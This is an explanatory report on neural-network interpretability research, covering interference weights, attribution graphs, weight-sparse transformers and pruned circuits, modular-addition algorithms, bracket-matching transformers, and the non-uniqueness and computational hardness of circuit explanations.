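Nick Cammarata, who led the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, disputes the need for new units. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes his argument that superposition was not why neurons in early networks seemed to have several meanings, and that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept. If he is right, neurons may be better units than many researchers thought, but that wouldn't account for the weight from "IN" to "utions", which doesn't pass through a neuron.

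### Explaining one prompt at a time

Anthropic's researchers had already encountered interference in much larger models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which can form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

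In the research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that leads the model to name a game linked it to features with no apparent connection to games. They also examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a substantial share linked features that were never active together in that sample. They call this result suggestive but not conclusive, since the features might be active together in other text. Turner and colleagues attribute the result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it comes from the research model.

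One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret, but it can hide inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the connection gets a score of zero however important it is.

Another remedy is to study a narrow task and exclude the features that have nothing to do with it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 connect to features for sums ending in 5.

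For most of their work, Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs, which explain the model's response to a single prompt, instead of global weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for developing these graphs. To build one, the researchers run the model on the prompt, record which features are active, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is its activation times the virtual weight between them, plus any contribution through attention heads. The graph leaves out the weights of inactive features. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active per token.

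The graph for 36 + 59 has one set of paths that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. Reversing the activations of the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the first set and left the second mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit as the graph predicts. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, but the corresponding experiment on the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph was therefore better at predicting which part of the answer would change than what the new digit would be.

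Attribution graphs don't remove all interference. If two features are active together and one weakens the other only because they share dimensions, as in the second row of the three-feature table, the graph includes this effect, as it should, because the effect is part of how the model responded to that prompt. For the same reason, anyone predicting what a model will do can't simply ignore interference weights. A connection that is useless on the training text may still act on an unusual input. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention the hypothesis that such connections help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

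An attribution graph covers only one prompt. For each new prompt, the researcher has to run the model again and build a new graph.

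## Transformers trained to have mostly zero weights

Turner and colleagues removed useless connections after training and still had about a hundred million left. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They have released the models.

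After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zero weight can return if an update makes it larger than one of the weights still in use. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, or channels, and were trained on Python code written by other language models. A table of 4.2 million numbers, which scores every possible next token given only the current one, stays dense. The table is easy to read, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

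Leo Gao, who led the study, argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training a transformer to have mostly zero weights is a very direct way to get rid of interference weights. A zero weight can't interfere with anything, but the study reports that some concepts, especially in harder tasks, are still spread over several units that also do other things, so the remaining weights may still interfere.

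### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a Python snippet. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone. The network's nodes are its neurons, attention channels (single entries of a query, key or value), and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

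The search gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to reduce both task error and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. The switches are the same for every prompt and token. The target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuit size is the geometric mean of the number of remaining edges across the 20 tasks.

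The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal loss on general text. When Gao and colleagues switched off a task's circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a string, edge by edge

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. The text just before the closing quote may be identical in both cases, so the model has to use the opening quote to choose the closing one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

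| Edges | From | To | What the connection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | channel 207 | neuron 863 | activates the neuron at an opening double quote |
| 1 | channel 205 | neuron 2790 | activates the neuron at an opening single quote |
| 2 | both neurons | channel 985 | makes the channel positive at either kind of quote |
| 2 | both neurons | channel 460 | makes the channel positive at a double quote and negative at a single one |
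| 1 | channel 985 | a key channel of head 82 | draws the head's attention to the quote |
| 1 | channel 460 | a value channel of head 82 | gives the head the type of quote to copy |
| 1 | the same value channel | channel 83 | writes the type of quote at the current position |

The two neurons are in the first layer, and the attention head is in a later one. The head's query is almost the same at every position, so its attention depends on the keys, which are high at the opening quote. Channel 83 is then positive inside a double-quoted string and negative inside a single-quoted one, and the output matrix turns this into a score for the matching closing token. Nine fixed weights therefore explain why the model responds differently to the same recent text.

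Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Gao and colleagues found that doing so raised the loss on general text by 0.000026 nats, while removing the query altogether raised it by 0.000147 nats.

Gao and colleagues used examples of the task, as well as the weights, to find this circuit. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers identified the nine that matter by pruning on those examples. They are optimistic that someone could have traced this circuit without the examples, but less optimistic about two others they studied, whose main components have 100 and 283 edges. They chose all three for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

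### Predicting a mistake

The circuit with 283 edges determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head attends evenly to all the text so far, which averages the output of a channel that detects opening brackets. A later head detects whether this average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15.

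| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

The trained model makes both mistakes. For long lists, Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the unpruned network, where the failures followed the falling activation of the channel that holds the average. These mistakes support the explanation better than the circuit's small size does, because pruning did not select the circuit for its errors on these inputs.

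### What the zeros cost

For a network of a fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider network has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights, and that each neuron then has fewer of them. Their largest networks had about 1.9 billion weights, of which at most 14.8 million were nonzero. They have not managed to keep circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text also improved the models but generally made the circuits larger.

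Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

Deleting weights from a finished network takes much less compute than training a sparse one, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed 70% or more of the weights from vision transformers. The resulting circuits contained fewer weights but generally involved more nodes than before. The benefit in Gao and colleagues' models probably comes from training the network under the restriction, so that it learns a computation that needs few connections.

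### One weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tried to describe when a weight matters anywhere in the training text. Their automated procedure has three steps:

1. It sets one weight to zero, finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and keeps those that account for 90% of the total change.
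2. It shows these tokens, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions.
3. It scores each candidate with the two-sided ablation test described at the beginning of this report, and keeps the best.

Let L be the loss of the intact model and L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. If restoring the weight only where the description applies gives a loss of L₁, the description's recovery is

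1 − (L₁ − L) / (L₀ − L).

The inverse uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the description does not apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of all tokens. A description that picks half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

Removing one weight from Gao and colleagues' model raises the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" eliminates the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else has no effect.

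Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. Two of these, one sparse and one dense, come from Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) and were trained on simple short stories. To pass the strictest test, a description must score reliably well across ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new text | Passed the strictest test |
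|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is large, and it grows as the test gets stricter. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, but the dense model's stream has only 128 channels and the sparse models' have at least 1,024, so some of the difference may come from width.

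Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter passed. The weights that failed may still have simple roles, because the Python functions can only express patterns in nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark can either open or close a string. Letting the description also use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

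A passing score means that someone can predict when a weight matters, but not what effect it has. The descriptions of several weights can reveal more when read together. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its input weights matter at those verbs and raise its activation, while others matter at verbs of thought, such as "believed", and lower it. The neuron's activation alone would not reveal these separate influences.

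### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori repeated the pruning experiments on two-layer models and mostly confirmed the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found that several worked differently from the complete models.

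In one model, an attention head attends strongly to the name when predicting the pronoun. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still predicts the right pronoun because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Other nodes represent different things in the pruned circuit. One is positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned circuit.

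Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The prompts for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules give the right answer.

| Names, in order | Match the first name | Use the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Leo, Alex (both male) | him | her |

The complete model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning procedure 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts. A researcher who examined only one of these circuits might have wrongly concluded that the model uses that rule.

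Pruning even found a circuit that continues with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a task the model had no reason to learn. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

### How the search finds them

Switching off a node edits the network, so searching through possible circuits also means searching through edited networks. A network with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ possible circuits of 30 nodes. Some of them may do a task by accident, and a search that rewards only low loss and small size has no criterion for rejecting them.

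Suppose that two nodes respond to female names, and that one raises the score of "when" by 3 while the other lowers it by 3. Their effects cancel in the complete model, so a female name doesn't change the score. If the search switches off the second node, a female name raises the score by 3, which is an effect that the remaining node has but the complete model does not.

Drori identified a further cause in the normalisation step, which rescales the stream to a standard length. If a node contributes 0.5 towards the right answer in a stream of length 10, it contributes 0.05 after rescaling to length 1. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 1, the same node contributes 0.5, so a few nodes can produce an effect that originally took many. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one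 model but worse in another, so this was not a full solution.

Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes in the circuit for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their method is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but thought it unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Drori's results make that harder to assume, although they don't establish how often using averages has this effect.

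The commenters who replied to Drori mostly took the problem seriously. One had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, and described as very crisp the evidence that nodes behave differently after pruning. Another had seen similar failures when pruning components found by parameter decomposition, and suggested a harder test in which the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to switch off to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on one lucky combination of deletions would fail this test. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break faithful circuits too.

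Drori criticizes the pruning procedure, not sparse training. The criticism applies less to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results, because they changed one weight at a time in an otherwise complete network. In their test, the two weights that begin the string-closing circuit, from channels 207 and 205, scored 0.99 and 0.98. The bracket circuit also has independent support, because researchers used it to correctly predict an error in the unpruned model.

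### From a sparse model to a dense one

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model explains only that model. Most models in use are dense, and they may do the same task in another way. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly (a correlation of 0.93, against 0.94 between two dense models), but models can do this without sharing a mechanism.

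They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, they added a bridge, a pair of simple maps that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, partly on hybrid runs that start in one model and finish in the other. In these runs, they trained the predictions to match the dense model's.

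To test the link, Gao and colleagues gave both models a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted one. When they passed this change through the bridge to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply. They describe the results as preliminary.

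These experiments are good evidence that the dense model has and uses a direction for the quote type. They don't show which of the model's weights compute the quote type, or that a single head copies it. The bridges match activations between layers, and two layers can produce matching activations in different ways. A more demanding test would use a sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake in the dense model.

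Comparing the circuits directly is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers on short logical proofs. The ten most important attention heads in a dense model overlapped a lot with the top ten in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since two networks can carry out the same procedure in differently numbered units.

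In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid using a second model by approximating a weight matrix of the dense model as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between these matrices reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. On several tasks, circuits made of these units had fewer connections than circuits from a transcoder, including in a model with 27 billion parameters, where they replaced only one matrix. They select a circuit by ranking the units individually instead of training switches for all of them together, which makes them less likely to select a combination that does well by chance. But they too judge a circuit by how well it does the task with everything else held at its average, so it would be worth testing their circuits on prompts like Drori's same-gender sentences.

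## Networks that behave alike but compute differently

Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models may make similar predictions in different ways. Small tasks are better for studying this possibility because researchers can check every answer and compare entire mechanisms. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

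### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly too. To find out how, they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the matrix that encodes the input numbers. Only six frequencies in the matrix were non-negligible, and the rest of the network used five of them.

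A sine and a cosine of the same frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the network places each number at an angle. With 12 numbers and a frequency of 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 + 9 | 420°, the same as 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The network never handles the angles themselves. It gets the third row from the first two with the standard trigonometric identities:

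cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The score for each possible answer c is then the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87. Because the identities multiply a value computed from one number by a value computed from the other, the effect of the 9 depends on the number before it. The highest-scoring answer is 2 when that number is 5, and 1 when it is 4.

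With 113 numbers, a single frequency would separate neighbouring answers poorly. At a frequency of 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues' analysis is about as complete as any of a trained transformer. They could read the first and last steps from the weights. The matrix from the 512 hidden units to the 113 scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. For the step in between, they also needed activations, so they ran the network on every pair. Its activity along the ten corresponding directions followed cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much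 worse, and removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%.

### A second way to add

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59, but in some they fixed the attention to be the same for every input. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but they used a different algorithm, which the researchers call the pizza.

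The pizza starts by averaging the two points. For 5 and 9 on the 12-hour circle, the midpoint is x = −0.43, y = −0.25, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210 degrees. This is half of 420. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at 30 and 210 degrees, and each of the other possible sums has its own line. The network therefore only needs to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. One way to do this uses absolute values:

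X = |x| − |y| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18

Y = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (0.68 − 0.18) / √2 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so the network doesn't have to multiply its inputs. The trained networks use a more complicated version of the same approximation.

The pizza algorithm has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, although modulo 12 the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

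Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test their interpretation. When they kept only one circle in the number encodings, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two inputs, as predicted. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network was right 91.4% of the time and the clock network 100%.

They also compared the output scores of the pizza network, reduced to one circle, with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained 75%. Someone who knew only about the clock might have accepted 75% as a decent fit and blamed the rest on noise.

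As Zhong and colleagues increased the share of ordinary attention relative to fixed attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a higher share. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict criterion for a circular encoding, and in networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add.

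### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two forms of one algorithm. The paper bases this on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. For example, suppose the 5 + 9 is to be computed modulo 12. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2, the only number in both sets.

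A wave can pick out a set of evenly spaced numbers. At a frequency of 4, each number on a 12-hour circle lands 120 degrees further round than the last, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 share the same point. If the circle has a prime number of positions, such as 59, no frequency makes different numbers coincide, but every frequency brings some of them close together, which gives an approximate set. According to McCracken and colleagues, a network combines several of these approximate sets until only one answer fits them all well.

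They tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In both clock and pizza networks, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves mostly preserved accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to use frequencies that pick out exact sets.

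This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. The shared algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines its two inputs, and the clock and the pizza differ in that step. McCracken and colleagues themselves compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

Several of the same researchers later made a stronger claim, that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had released, and examined the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency. If the clock network had already added the angles by this point, its inputs should form a circle. The inputs formed a filled disc in both networks, which is what averaging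 two points produces.

The disc is a serious problem for the original description of the clock. But it doesn't explain why the two networks react so differently when they have only one circle left, so the networks may start in the same way and then diverge. Part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may come from measuring different things. They fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, while the later papers fitted the inputs. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves can create products of waves. Whether to count one algorithm or two depends on what one wants to predict. Knowing the shared strategy is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will use, but predicting which sums will fail after an edit requires knowing the details.

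Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which made their algorithm look much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance comes from analysing them with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying 2 by 5 means adding the exponents to get 3⁷, which equals 3 modulo 7. With waves defined on the exponents instead of the numbers, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a very different kind of network, an image generator, in which trigonometric addition also appears.

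### Matching brackets

Looking at one attention pattern or weight matrix can be even more misleading. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers that predict the correct type of closing bracket in sequences nested up to a fixed depth. After ( [ ], for example, the next closing bracket must be round because only the first bracket is still open.

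They proved that if the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth, the second layer must meet a balance condition. The attention scores of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket may differ, but the difference must be the same whichever position is attending to them. Adding a matched pair to a sequence doesn't change which bracket may come next, so the pair's two contributions should cancel. A fixed difference in scores means a fixed ratio of attention. For example, if the opening bracket always gets twice as much attention, the two contributions cancel when the closing bracket's vector is twice as long and points in the opposite direction.

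Many attention patterns satisfy the condition. In the simplest case, an opening bracket contributes +1 for its type and depth and a closing bracket contributes −1, so matching brackets need equal scores. The following two attention patterns both meet this requirement.

| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | Total for square brackets | Total for the open round bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
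| Mostly to square brackets | 9% | 36% | 36% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0.09 |

Only the first bracket's contribution remains in either pattern, and after a normalisation step rescales it, the two heads give the same answer. The square brackets have no effect on the answer, but they receive 73% of the second head's attention, so someone who looked at that attention would probably conclude that the answer depends on them.

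Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single weight matrices. A sufficiently large transformer with random weights can closely approximate any small transformer once the right entries are set to zero. The remaining entries keep their random values, so no individual matrix has to look related to brackets.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, networks that solved the task well after ordinary training had very different attention patterns, even when the first layer was restricted to encoding each bracket's type and depth. Few of the patterns resembled the obvious solution of attending to the last open bracket. The balance condition was more useful than the patterns, because penalising violations of it during training helped the networks handle longer sequences than they had trained on.

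### Where the agreement ends

Networks that give the same outputs on every training input can give different outputs on others. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 networks, each with two neurons and four weights, from different random initializations. Each network's activity started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. In some trained networks the activity settled near the target, in some it kept circling past it, and in others it passed through it and then faded to zero.

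A version without the nonlinearity shows how this can happen. If the weight matrix has rows (1, −b) and (b, 1), the activity rotates by b radians per unit of time. In 10 units, it makes a quarter turn with b = 0.157 and one and a quarter turns with b = 0.785, so both networks reach the target exactly. Two units later, the first is at 108 degrees and the second at 180. Testing only at time 10 would not distinguish them, but someone who knows the weights can predict both positions at any time.

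Turner, Dabholkar and Barak found similar differences in larger networks trained on three tasks from neuroscience, with 400 networks per task. In one task, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart and must then produce its own pulse after the same interval. When the first pulse arrived, one network in effect began counting down from the longest interval, and the second pulse moved it back to an earlier point in the countdown. When the researchers delayed the second pulse beyond the training range, this network responded before the pulse arrived. Another network entered a repeating cycle while it waited, so it could wait longer.

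The networks' long-term behaviour fell into a few types, much as Langdon and Engel's 200 choice networks fell into three clusters. Activity on the training inputs partly predicted a network's type. This is encouraging for neuroscientists, who often cannot test an animal far outside the conditions it was trained on.

Even a single network may use several mechanisms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms after a brief cue. Some switches brought in different neurons. Others shifted the average activity, which changed the gain of the connections. Still others changed the timing of the neurons so that some rhythms cancelled in the output. The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs, but in every run the slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons.

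### Many explanations of one network

In the examples so far, different networks share a behaviour. Their weights distinguish them, which is a good reason to read weights. It is more worrying if a single network fits many incompatible explanations even when all its weights are known.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit. On average, about 536 assignments were consistent with each circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

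They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. To test a match, they replaced some of the network's activity with its activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These are undercounts, because there were too many circuits to try them all. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

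A small network built by hand shows how two explanations can both pass. It has four hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), h3 = ReLU(a − b), h4 = ReLU(b − a)

Its output is ½(h1 − 2h2) + ½(h3 + h4), and anything above 0.2 counts as a 1.

| a | b | First pair, ½(h1 − 2h2) | Second pair, ½(h3 + h4) | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
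| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Either pair alone computes XOR on the four ordinary inputs. The first checks that at least one input is on but not both, and the second checks whether the inputs differ. A researcher who found only one pair would have a circuit that matches XOR on all four inputs, but would have only half the explanation of how the network computes it. The two pairs give different outputs in the last row, which uses an input the network was not designed for.

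In this case the explanations don't conflict, because the network does both things at once and a complete explanation would include both. Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may also be parts of a larger whole. Others may be products of the search, since the researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and Drori showed that cutting parts out of a network can create circuits that the intact network doesn't use. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four basic inputs. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested them by changing activity inside the network. The counts are stronger evidence that the usual tests are too lenient than that each network has thousands of mechanisms.

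### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatic one is that an explanation only has to be useful, so if two explanations both predict what a network will do and how to change it, a researcher can use either. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Explanations can also coexist because they answer different questions or leave out different details, as the clock and the remainder theorem do.

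The physics comparison applies only to explanations that agree on every question someone might ask. The two versions of mechanics always give the same position for a planet, but the two halves of the XOR network disagree when a is 2, so choosing between the halves matters to anyone worried about unusual inputs.

Another reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Preferring the simplest one is of limited help, because many circuits are about equally simple, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Méloux and colleagues think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, or show that the parts it omits have no effect. In the hand-built example, this would rule out either pair alone. They also suggest combining several kinds of test, as biologists do. Their results come from tiny networks. They accept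 that the problem may be smaller in large models trained on rich data, but think anyone who believes this should have to demonstrate it.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Whether an explanation is unique is a separate question from whether anyone can find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied two versions of the search in ordinary ReLU networks:

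- Given a network, one input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the network for that input?
- Is there a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the network for every possible input?

They proved that both problems are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and almost all computer scientists believe none exists.

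For one of their proofs, Adolfi and colleagues turn a known hard problem into a network. The problem is to decide, from a list of which guests at a party know each other, whether some group of k guests all know one another. They build a four-layer network with a unit for each guest, a unit for each pair who know each other, and two more units. They set its weights so that a small enough circuit exists exactly when such a group does. For a group of three, the circuit has eight units: three for the guests, three for the pairs and the extra two. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also find such groups quickly.

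The search remains hard even when it is limited to small circuits. A network of 1,000 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of eight units. Adolfi and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption, no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, even if the weights are small and the network has few inputs and outputs. They also report that approximating the smallest circuit is infeasible.

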